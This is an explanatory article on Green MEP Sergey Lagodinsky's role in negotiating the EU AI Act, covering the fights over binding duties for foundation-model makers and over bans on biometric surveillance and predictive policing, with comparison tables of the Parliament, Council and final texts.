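# Sergey Lagodinsky and the rules for general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

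## Who Sergey Lagodinsky is and what a shadow rapporteur does

Sergey Lagodinsky is a German lawyer and Green politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. He was one of two members who negotiated the EU's AI Act for Greens/EFA, a parliamentary group of Greens and regionalist parties that then also included a few Pirate party members. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets rules for AI according to the risk it poses. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), an overview for Parliament's research service, described it as the first binding law in the world to cover AI across all sectors.

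Lagodinsky took a side in three disputes that shaped the Act, though he did not write it and his group did not lead on it. One dispute was over binding duties for the makers of large AI models, and another was over police use of facial recognition in public. The last began after the Act was adopted and was over how far the EU should soften or delay it.

### Career

Lagodinsky was born to a Russian-Jewish family in Astrakhan in 1975 and moved with them to Germany in 1993. He studied law in Göttingen and public administration at Harvard, then wrote a doctoral thesis at Humboldt University on freedom of speech and antisemitism, according to a Freie Universität Berlin event notice (2021). His 2014 book, *Contexts of Antisemitism*, deals with the same conflict in German and international law, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Sergey Lagodinsky*. Both works address a conflict of rights,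 namely how much speech a state may restrict to protect a minority from hatred.

From 2003 to 2008 he worked for the Berlin office of the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation. He then worked as an attorney at the international law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe. From 2012 to 2019, according to Global Data Innovation's *Dr Sergey Lagodinsky*, he ran the department for the EU, North America and Turkey at the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens.

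Lagodinsky joined the Social Democrats (SPD) in 2001 and helped found their Jewish working group. In 2011 the SPD dropped its attempt to expel Thilo Sarrazin, a former Berlin finance minister whose best-selling book attacked Muslim immigration. Lagodinsky told the press that the decision was "unacceptable" (Axelrod, 2011, *German party under fire over Sarrazin*). In his resignation letter, quoted in The Independent's *Return of anti-Muslim author leaves German left wing in crisis*, he wrote that he had hoped to revive Germany's Jewish tradition together with other minority and majority groups, and that this hope was "now dashed". He joined the Greens the same year. Discrimination and fundamental rights were his subjects well before he turned to AI.

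In his first term in Parliament, from 2019 to 2024, Lagodinsky was a vice-chair of the legal affairs committee. Since June 2024 he has been a vice-chair of the Greens/EFA group, responsible for foreign affairs and digital policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sergey Lagodinsky*.

### Earlier work on AI

Lagodinsky's work on AI law began before the Commission had proposed the Act. Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's records, includes three AI reports from that period in its list *20 Shadow reports of Sergey LAGODINSKY*. All three came from the legal affairs committee. The first was about a framework for the ethics of AI and robotics, and the second was about civil liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm. Both included a request that the Commission propose legislation. The third covered AI in international law, including military uses. He followed all three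 for his group as shadow rapporteur, the role he later had on the AI Act.

His amendments to the international law report give a slight indication of what he wanted. Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2020/2013(INI)* lists 25 that he tabled in the civil liberties committee in July 2020. The first four add references to higher law at the start of the text: the EU's founding values, the treaty articles against discrimination, the right to petition, and the articles of the Charter of Fundamental Rights on non-discrimination and cultural diversity. These references treat AI as a matter of fundamental rights, but they impose no duties and don't show what he would have required of the companies that build it.

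His other digital files, which were closer to enforceable law, include the revised directive on liability for defective products and the rules that let authorities in one member state demand electronic evidence from service providers in another.

### How the Act came about

Only the European Commission may propose an EU law of this type. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then each adopt a position and have to agree on a single text. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

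The governments adopted their common position first, in December 2022. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a summary of the procedure, lists the main changes. The Council narrowed the definition of an AI system, excluded national security, defence and military uses from the law, and added provisions for AI that can serve many purposes.

Parliament needed another six months. It had given the bill to both the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The committees debated a first draft on 11 May 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reported that the draft used the broadest possible definition of AI, while the Council would move toward a narrower one. The political groups then bargained for almost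 a year. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*, they reached a common position on 27 April 2023, after the committee vote had been postponed several times.

The two committees adopted the text in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023). The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June, and talks with the Council were due to begin that evening.

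These talks, known as the trilogue, are closed meetings in which negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording. For the AI Act, they met in June, July, September, October and December 2023, and reached a provisional agreement on 9 December. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force that August.

### Rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs

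For each bill, the responsible committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its report and presents it to the full Parliament. The AI Act had two: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, for LIBE. Under the rules of procedure at the time (European Parliament, 2023), two committees that shared a file worked from a single draft by both rapporteurs and voted on it together.

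Under the rules, each of the other groups may name one shadow rapporteur for a report, to follow its progress and "find compromises within the committee on behalf of the group". Members mostly volunteer for these posts based on their own interests, and the group's coordinator in the committee steps in when several want the same one.

In committee, the main difference between the two roles is that the rapporteur drafts the text. The rapporteur writes the first version and, once members have tabled their amendments, the compromise amendments, which merge rival proposals into wording that a majority can accept. The European Parliament's *Reports*, a standard note on members' pages, assigns rapporteurs this task and the negotiations with the shadows. A shadow can table amendments, as can any other committee member, but the post also gives the shadow a place in the negotiations over compromises.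 The shadow's influence there depends on votes. A rapporteur who wants a broad majority has a reason to adopt part of a shadow's text, but can refuse if a majority is already secured without it.

In a trilogue, the rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the committee chair or a vice-chair presides over it. Shadow rapporteurs belong to the team if their group wishes to take part, and every team member must receive the documents at least 48 hours before a meeting, or 24 hours in urgent cases. Lagodinsky therefore had a right to be on the team and to see the documents in advance, a right that most members of Parliament did not have.

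Lagodinsky had no veto. Once negotiators reach a provisional agreement, the lead committees accept or reject it in a single vote, and normally the full Parliament does the same. A group that objects to one part can ask Parliament to vote on amendments instead, but it needs a majority for that too. So a shadow rapporteur whose group dislikes half of a compromise must usually, like other members, accept all of it or vote against it.

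Steinecke (2022), in *Shadows as leaders?*, examined 1,524 committee amendments and found that shadow rapporteurs shape the committee's report and act as a check on the rapporteur. This is decent evidence that the role is more than ceremonial. But the study concerns amendments in committee, where Parliament fixes its mandate, and changes won there can still be lost in the talks with the Council. The study is also about shadow rapporteurs in general, so it cannot show which lines of the AI Act exist because of Lagodinsky. The adopted text alone cannot show that either, because the groups negotiated their common position among themselves.

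He has also held the lead role on other files. Parltrack's *6 Reports of Sergey LAGODINSKY* includes the report on additional procedural rules for enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

### How the Greens divided the work

Because two committees shared responsibility for the AI Act, most groups named two shadow rapporteurs. The Social Democrats and Renew named only one each because they each already had a rapporteur. According to the Greens/EFA statement on the June 2023 vote, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, Lagodinsky was the group's shadow rapporteur for LIBE and his Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak was its shadow rapporteur for IMCO.

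Both committees voted on the whole text, so the procedure did not require Lagodinsky to handle policing and civil rights while van Sparrentak handled companies and products. Neither shadow had a part of the Act to themselves, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a speaker's profile, describes him as negotiating the Act "together with" van Sparrentak. Much of the surviving material from the negotiations consists of press releases and letters that carry both names. These are good evidence of what Lagodinsky was willing to sign, but weaker evidence that an idea or a phrase was his.

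Two Pirate members of the group also worked on the Act, though neither was its shadow rapporteur. Marcel Kolaja of the Czech Pirate Party was rapporteur for the culture and education committee's opinion on the Act, according to Patrick Breyer's website. A committee giving an opinion proposes amendments, which the lead committees must put to a vote, but it does not write the report. Kolaja also spoke for the group on biometric surveillance, for instance at a public event in Milan announced in Greens/EFA's *Stop Biometric Surveillance* (2022).

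Breyer, of the German Pirate Party, led the group's campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to Poliverso's *AI Act*, a repost of a Pirate statement. His formal part in the file was small. Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists ten amendments and one speech in the full Parliament. The first amendment concerned the definition of remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least three people spoke publicly for the group on this subject, so a statement by Breyer or Kolaja is not evidence of Lagodinsky's own view.

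### The risk classes and the model with no fixed use

The Act sorts AI systems into four classes by risk. It prohibits practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, can enter the market only if they meet requirements, including those on risk management, testing and training data. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, so that people can tell, for example, that a video is a deep fake. Everything else, such as spam filters, counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no further duties.

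A system's risk class depends mostly on what it is for. Madiega (2023), in the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, described the Commission's framework as focusing on "the specific utilisation of AI systems and associated risks". This made sense for much of the AI on sale in 2021. For example, a company that sells a tool for screening job applications knows what the tool will do and can test it for that.

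A large language model does not fit the scheme. The same model can filter spam, which is minimal risk, or rank job applicants, which is high risk, and its maker may not have chosen either use. Under the logic of the 2021 proposal, the high-risk duties would fall on the firm that turns the model into a recruitment tool. That firm would be responsible for training data it had never seen and could not change. The maker could change the data but might have no duties, because a model without a stated purpose does not belong to any particular risk class.

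The original design still had the advantage of regulating the settings where harm happens while leaving a model's harmless uses alone. But it could work only if whoever controlled the setting also controlled what could go wrong there, which was often not the case with large models.

The problem became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission's proposal. The Council's position of December 2022 imposed some requirements on general-purpose AI, but through implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts later. The governments thus agreed that the law should cover such systems but postponed much of the decision about what their makers would have to do.

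Agence Europe reported in April 2023 that new AI systems had prompted Parliament's rapporteurs to take up general-purpose AI in the last months of bargaining, and that some members would have preferred a separate law. Parliament instead wrote the rules into the AI Act. Its June position set out layered duties for general-purpose AI, including what it called foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models". Under either term, the maker of a model would have duties of its own, regardless of what its customers did with the model. Several governments soon tried to make those duties voluntary.

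## Binding duties for the makers of large AI models, 2023

### The pause letter and the reply from Parliament

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop work for six months on anything stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 26,000 people had signed by mid-April, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*. The letter warned of misinformation on a new scale and of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans, as summarised in The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023).

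Twelve members of the European Parliament, including Lagodinsky, answered on 17 April with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). The other signatories included both rapporteurs, Kim van Sparrentak, and six more shadow rapporteurs. The twelve represented five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR.

They agreed with what they called the letter's core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention", and said they shared some of its concerns. They disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without saying which. They took no position on the pause. They asked other countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint, and called on US President Joe Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a world summit on AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, didn't mind the charge of alarmism.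 He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing."

The twelve signatories wrote that the AI Act was a tool for specific high-risk uses and that this was no longer enough. They were "determined to provide", within the Act, rules made specifically for foundation models. This promise mattered for the law because it committed each of them, including Lagodinsky, to a legislative result. It is harder to tell how much he worried about the technology, since a text that twelve politicians from five groups can sign will leave out most of what they disagree about.

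The pause letter probably didn't start this work. A parliamentary draft of 14 April, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), already defined a foundation model, and defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold". The draft gave no figure for this threshold, but the final law also uses computing power to identify the most powerful models.

### Article 28b

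Parliament kept the promise in a new Article 28b. The duties fell on the provider, the company that develops the model or has it developed. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explained that the article did not cover companies that only used a foundation model, though they could still have to meet the duties for high-risk AI systems.

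Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, went through most of the duties when the committees agreed the text in May. A provider had to:

- show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, both before and throughout development;
- examine whether its data sources were suitable and whether they contained biases;
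- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- follow standards on sustainability;
- write extensive technical documentation, and instructions that firms building on the model could understand;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database before releasing it.

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to make sure people could tell they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material they had used for training.

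The first duty on the list, and the most demanding, would have required the maker of a language model to foresee harm to democracy and the rule of law from uses that other companies had not yet thought of. In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, the law firm Fieldfisher judged that if the text were already in force, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market immediately. The text was untested, and a regulator might have accepted less than Fieldfisher expected. But "appropriate levels" of predictability had no agreed measure in 2023, so a company couldn't know in advance whether it had complied.

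The European Parliament debated the text in plenary on 13 June 2023, and *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) is the verbatim record. Van Sparrentak welcomed legal limits "instead of self-regulation" for large models such as ChatGPT. Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, said voluntary codes were useful as long as nobody tried to replace binding rules with them. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and shadow rapporteur for Renew, said that opportunity and risk always lie in the application, and that Parliament had therefore chosen quality standards for general-purpose AI over bans or a high-risk label.

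Lagodinsky's speech does not mention ChatGPT, generative AI or foundation models. He spoke about discrimination, surveillance and emotion recognition, and said that most applications would fall outside the rules, which he thought was right. He said Parliament had chosen "technology realism" between pessimism and optimism about technology. In the press release after the vote, van Sparrentak claimed credit for the first "strict and binding rules for models like ChatGPT or Dall-E", while Lagodinsky, as quoted by Greens/EFA, praised the fundamental rights assessment and the bans, and called the rules as a whole a "reasonable balance" between regulation and incentives for innovation. He supported Article 28b as part of a package that he defended in public, but van Sparrentak made the argument for it in those two days.

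Parliament adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported.

### Spain's two tiers and the break of 10 November

As a compromise, Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models and lighter ones for the rest, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. The stricter rules included audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Spain also proposed a rule for suppliers of general-purpose systems whose customers used them in risky ways. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), these suppliers would have had to name the possible high-risk uses and give customers the information they needed to comply.

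Parliament was willing to accept this. Dragoș Tudorache, the other rapporteur, expected the talks to narrow the set of models the rules covered, and said he was looking for technical criteria to do it. But he did not expect the rules to be dropped. "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears," he told Fleming-Jones in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, the day before the October trilogue.

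Less than three weeks later, on 9 November, several governments spoke out in a Council working group against any regulation of foundation models. At a technical meeting the next day, France, Germany and other large countries called for the planned rules to be dropped, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the middle of the following week he thought the odds were back to even, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

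On 15 November, Benifei said that the deadlock might end if the details were moved from the law to later implementing acts, though he added that "delegating is not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

### The case for self-regulation

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy, the three largest EU economies, circulated an informal position paper, or non-paper, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, the finished products, but wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models underneath.

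Their main argument relied on the Act's own premise. They wrote that the law regulates the application of AI and "not the technology as such", and that the inherent risks lie in the application. Hahn had said nearly the same in June while supporting Article 28b, so the premise alone doesn't settle whether Article 28b was justified. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, which supported the paper, made a point that strengthens the argument: a model's provider can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of every application that others build. On this view, Article 28b would have made providers answerable for the decisions of other companies, which already had duties under the high-risk rules.

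The governments also objected to "un-tested norms". In 2023 the methods for testing large models were new and changing quickly. Amending an EU law takes years, while developers can revise a code of conduct in months. If the legislator picks the wrong test, companies will spend money on passing it without addressing the real danger.

The last argument was industrial. The non-paper says only that "European players" should be able to emerge, without naming any, but the press named two. According to Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, the German government was an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, a start-up with money from SAP and Bosch, while the French firm Mistral had put its co-founder Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, in charge of its lobbying. Even so, the argument can be taken seriously. Much of the cost of compliance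 is the same for small and large developers, and OpenAI or Google could pay it more easily, so rules written with American giants in mind could have protected them from European competitors.

The governments instead proposed a model card, a data sheet for each model. It would include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the known limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. An AI governance body could check the cards and would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the violations during an observation period, the EU could set up sanctions after a further impact assessment.

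So the card was mandatory in name, but a company that published a poor one, or none, would at first have risked only its reputation. The governments also wanted models to be red-teamed and secured against abuse, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that all the risk lies in the application. By asking for these checks on the technology, they conceded that some dangers are present in a model before any customer uses it. The remaining dispute was over whether anyone could be made to deal with those dangers.

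### The answer from Parliament

"We cannot accept [their] proposal on foundation models," Voss wrote in a post that Meyer quotes. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, the same things Parliament wanted in the law. In his view, the two sides disagreed less about what a responsible developer should do than about whether the law should require it.

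Table.Media's *AI Act: MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023) reported on 21 November that MPs had rejected the proposal and that a meeting of the shadow rapporteurs due the day before had not taken place. According to the article, statutory rules also had little chance of winning a qualified majority in the Council. Spain said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep looking for an agreement.

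The dispute was awkward for Lagodinsky because his own party, the Greens, governed Germany with the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP, and that government was now asking Parliament to give up what he had promised in April. His signature and his defence of the June text show that he supported binding rules, but not what he thought of the ministers in Berlin. Voss's views are no guide to his, since Voss's party was in opposition in Germany and could attack the government's position without harming itself.

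Others in Germany objected too. The country's data protection authorities sided with Parliament at the end of November, according to Table.Media. At a press briefing on 7 December with the legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Sandra Wachter, published by the Science Media Center (2023), one speaker said that self-regulation fails as soon as a company loses interest, citing Elon Musk, who took Twitter out of such an arrangement. This is probably the best short answer to the non-paper, because a company can leave even a well-written, up-to-date code once it becomes expensive to follow.

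### The December deal

The negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. By then the Commission had drafted a compromise that avoided the term "foundation model". It would have required the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called this "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands.

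The last trilogue began on 6 December. The talks took 37 hours, according to *The European AI Act is here!* by Breton (2023), the commissioner in charge. They produced binding rules for all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and a second tier of rules for models with "systemic risk". These became Articles 51 to 55 of the Act.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model that falls below this threshold in the upper tier because of its capabilities or reach.

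Suppose a company trains a GPT-4-class generative model with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold, and has an annual worldwide turnover of €10 billion. The table shows what it would have owed under each text.

| | Article 28b (Parliament, June 2023) | Non-paper (November 2023) | Articles 51 to 55 (final Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, environment, democracy and rule of law | No separate duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level |
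| Testing | Test throughout development for performance, predictability and safety | Report red-teaming results on the model card | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing |
| Training data | Examine sources for suitability and bias | Report results of bias studies | Describe the data and the checks for bias in the documentation |
| Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions for firms that build on the model | Model card | Technical documentation for the authorities; information for firms that build on the model |
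| Copyright | Publish a summary of protected training data | Nothing | Adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of all training content |
| Security | "Appropriate levels" of cybersecurity | Security against abuse, through the code of conduct | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Environment | Follow standards for lower energy and resource use | Nothing | State the energy consumption |
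| Contact with authorities | Register the model in an EU database | Governance body may check the card | Notify the Commission; report serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher: here €200 million | None at first | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher: here €300 million |

Article 71 of Parliament's text and Article 101 of the final Act set the fines. Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

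### What Parliament won and lost

For a model of this size, Parliament got most of what it had asked for and a higher fine than it had proposed. The governments had opposed both a two-tier system and immediate sanctions, but the final Act has two tiers and fines. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) understated this when it reported that the Act regulates some things differently than the German government had wanted.

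Parliament lost ground on models below the threshold. Article 28b would have required every provider of a foundation model to look for risks and reduce them, but the final Act requires this only of providers in the upper tier. A company whose model needed half as much computing power as the threshold would normally have to provide documentation, give its customers information and meet the two copyright duties. Apart from the copyright duties, this is close to the model card in the non-paper, except that breaches can be fined. Parliament secured binding rules, but for most models their content was close to what the governments wanted.

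The Greens also got less than they wanted on environmental rules. Van Sparrentak had told the plenary in June that her group wanted mandatory environmental standards for systems like ChatGPT. The final Act requires providers to document how much energy a model uses but doesn't limit it.

Critics who wanted more regulation were fairly content. At another Science Media Center briefing in January 2024, Hacker called the provisions on foundation models narrow minimum rules and said the text was far from perfect but better than no regulation (Science Media Center, 2024). He welcomed the probable failure of the "fundamental opposition" from the German, French and Italian governments. In *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023), Philip Fox, an analyst at the Berlin think tank Kira, called the result the right step, but with gaps.

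Industry was angrier. The day after the deal, Bernhard Rohleder, the head of Bitkom, said that it went too far on generative AI and tied a regulatory millstone to companies (Bitkom 2023). His association had argued during the negotiations that a model's size does not measure its risk. The objection has some merit, because a small model trained on dangerous material can do more harm than a large one trained with care. Computing power is a practical measure, however, because a company can calculate it before release and an authority can check it afterwards. The Act uses it only as a presumption of risk, which answers part of Bitkom's objection, but a provider just above the threshold still has to persuade the Commission that its model is harmless enough to be exempted.

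## Facial recognition and other banned uses

### The event of November 2022

Lagodinsky left most of the public argument about large models to Kim van Sparrentak, but he argued the case on surveillance himself. On 8 November 2022, he, van Sparrentak and eight other members of the European Parliament, from four groups in all, hosted campaigners who wanted to ban biometric mass surveillance, which means tracking or sorting people in public by their faces, voices or other physical traits. According to the invitation, Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022), the ban had to bind companies as well as the police and apply at borders too.

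According to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, Lagodinsky said that neither a space nor a civil society is free if it is under surveillance. He concluded that surveillance is a problem both for individual civil rights and for the organisations that democracy depends on. This goes further than an argument from privacy. A man with nothing to hide might stay away from a demonstration because cameras could identify him. He loses little, but if thousands of people do the same, the organisers lose the demonstration, even if the police never misuse an image.

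More accurate cameras would strengthen Lagodinsky's argument, because people have more reason to avoid a camera that always recognises them. Greens/EFA also objected that facial recognition wrongly reports innocent people and discriminates against some groups, though better software would weaken that objection.

By then the liberal Renew group had come to support a ban on facial recognition in public crowds, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. Lagodinsky said that Renew did not yet agree on the need for a "catalogue", calling this "the new field of battle". He presumably meant a list of named practices, since the speakers also wanted to ban emotion recognition, lie detectors, and systems that sort people by gender or analyse their behaviour. With only a general ban on mass surveillance, any police force could argue that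 its system was not "mass". A list leaves less room for that argument but covers only the practices its drafters thought of.

### The vote of June 2023

Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 included a list of banned uses. In a press release that day, Lagodinsky named biometric mass surveillance, systems that recognise "emotions, gender or sexual orientation", and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crimes or offenders. He said that Russia and China already used such systems and that this harmed civil liberties. He also said that none of these bans had been in the Commission's proposal. This was an overstatement, because the Commission had proposed to ban live facial recognition by the police in public, with exceptions for cases such as terrorism (Biometric Update, *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough*,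 2021). Parliament removed the exceptions and added most of the other bans.

The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group, tried to restore some exceptions. Its amendment would have allowed live facial recognition in cases such as the aftermath of a terrorist attack or the search for a missing person. The amendment failed, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. After the vote, Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, still argued for exceptions within "strict guardrails", giving terrorism and missing children as examples.

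Most governments agreed with her, for understandable reasons. If someone abducts a child, the police are already allowed to send officers with a photograph to every station in the city. Software can do the same job faster by comparing the photograph with the faces on the stations' cameras, and a court can limit the search to one child and one day. The governments made a similar argument about people suspected of serious crimes.

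But the software has to scan every passer-by's face to find the child's, and the cameras and software have to be in place before the abduction. A city that wants them for one emergency must therefore build a system that could search for anyone. Lagodinsky's argument about civil society applies to that system even when the police leave it switched off.

Here too the German government, which included the Greens, wanted a weaker text than Parliament did. According to Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), it supported exceptions in the Council, although its coalition agreement suggested it would oppose them.

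### What the governments got in December

In the last trilogue, the negotiators turned to the bans after settling the rules for large models. Henning published the Council's list of demanded changes in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*. The governments wanted live recognition for three purposes: finding victims of certain crimes, preventing imminent threats, and locating suspects in 19 types of crime. They also wanted to let the police sort people by ethnicity, religion or political opinion if the trait had a direct link to a specific crime. Dragoș Tudorache reportedly supported the Council's demands for a time, while Brando Benifei opposed them. Parliament's side eventually answered with its own list.

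The table compares the results with the two earlier texts. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk.

| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for police, with exceptions for victims and missing children, imminent threats, and suspects in 32 types of crime | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats, and suspects in 16 types of crime |
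| Identification from recordings | High-risk | Ban, except for targeted searches over serious crimes, with a court's approval | High-risk, with approval needed for some searches |
| Emotion recognition | Duty to inform people; high-risk for police and border guards | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
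| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people | Ban for sensitive or protected traits, except in therapy with consent | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for some police work; high-risk for other sensitive traits |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | Ban on forecasts from profiling, personality traits, location or past crimes | Ban on forecasts about a person from profiling or personality traits alone; otherwise high-risk |

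The governments won most of what they wanted on policing, though Parliament cut the list of crimes for live searches from 19 to 16 by removing arson, computer crime and the smuggling of cultural goods. The outcome only partly matched what Lagodinsky had announced in June. Shops may not use software to guess a customer's sexual orientation from their face, but software that guesses gender probably counts only as high-risk. The Act bans employers from using emotion recognition to monitor their staff's moods, but it does not ban police from using it on suspects.

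### A search for one suspect

Suppose the police suspect a man of armed robbery. They know his name, have his photograph and believe that he will pass through a city's main station. Under Article 5, they need four things before they switch on live recognition:

1. a national law that allows live recognition for this purpose, because the Act does not itself give the police this power;
2. a crime that appears in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years (armed robbery is on the list);
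3. an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and an entry for the system in an EU database;
4. approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, for no more time, space and people than the search strictly needs.

In an emergency, the police may start using the system before registering it or getting approval, but they must request approval within 24 hours. The Council had asked for 48. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. The police may not make a decision that harms a person's legal position based on a software match alone. Under Article 14, two trained people should confirm the match separately, unless national or EU law treats this as disproportionate for the police.

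Now suppose the police want to look for the same man in last week's recordings from the station. Article 26 governs this once the Act's high-risk rules apply. The police need approval from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. The search must concern a specific offence, but it can be any offence, including shoplifting. They must note the search in the police file and include it in an annual report. If they only want to identify an unknown robber from a face in the recording, they need no approval, as long as objective facts link that face to the crime.

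The rules for live facial recognition are much stricter, so the definition of "live" matters a lot. To prevent evasion, the Act's definition includes "limited short delays", but it doesn't specify how many minutes that means. In *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, a motion by the Left party in the German parliament, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) warned that this unclear boundary leaves extra room for mass surveillance.

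### The dispute over the compromise

Lagodinsky, van Sparrentak and Breyer described the outcome in early 2024, in Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy*. They counted as gains the conditions on live searches, the bans on some kinds of emotion recognition and categorisation, and each country's right to pass stricter rules. Their losses included the failure to secure a complete ban on live recognition and a ban on police lie detectors. They had also wanted to limit searches of recordings to serious crimes, but wrote that this had "regretfully" not made it into the final text. They overstated the Act's transparency when they wrote that the police would have to register each use in a public database, because Article 49 puts police systems in a section that the public cannot see.

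Patrick Breyer was much harsher when writing on his own. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, he warned that cities could use recordings to drive out homeless people for trespassing or to prosecute graffiti sprayers. He also argued that the exceptions for live recognition would cancel out the ban. More than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed crimes, so a government could always name someone who might walk past a given camera.

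The text supports his point about recordings, since Article 26 does not require a serious offence. The claim about permanent live surveillance is weaker. A court that approved a search for 6,000 people in every square in Europe would be ignoring the limits on time, place and person. But those limits depend on how strictly courts and authorities apply them, and a request for one station and a few hundred names would be harder to refuse. Even that search would scan everyone at the station. If 100,000 people used it daily and the software wrongly matched one in a thousand, there would be about 100 false alarms each day, even if no wanted person came through.

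Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for Renew, objected to changes made to the text after the deal. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, she said the negotiators had agreed in early December to allow searches of recordings only with a court's approval and for a fixed list of crimes. The Council's legal text, drafted by 22 December, no longer contained those limits. The joint Green account supports her claim that the limit to serious crimes was missing. The final Act does require approval for some searches, but an administrative authority can give it.

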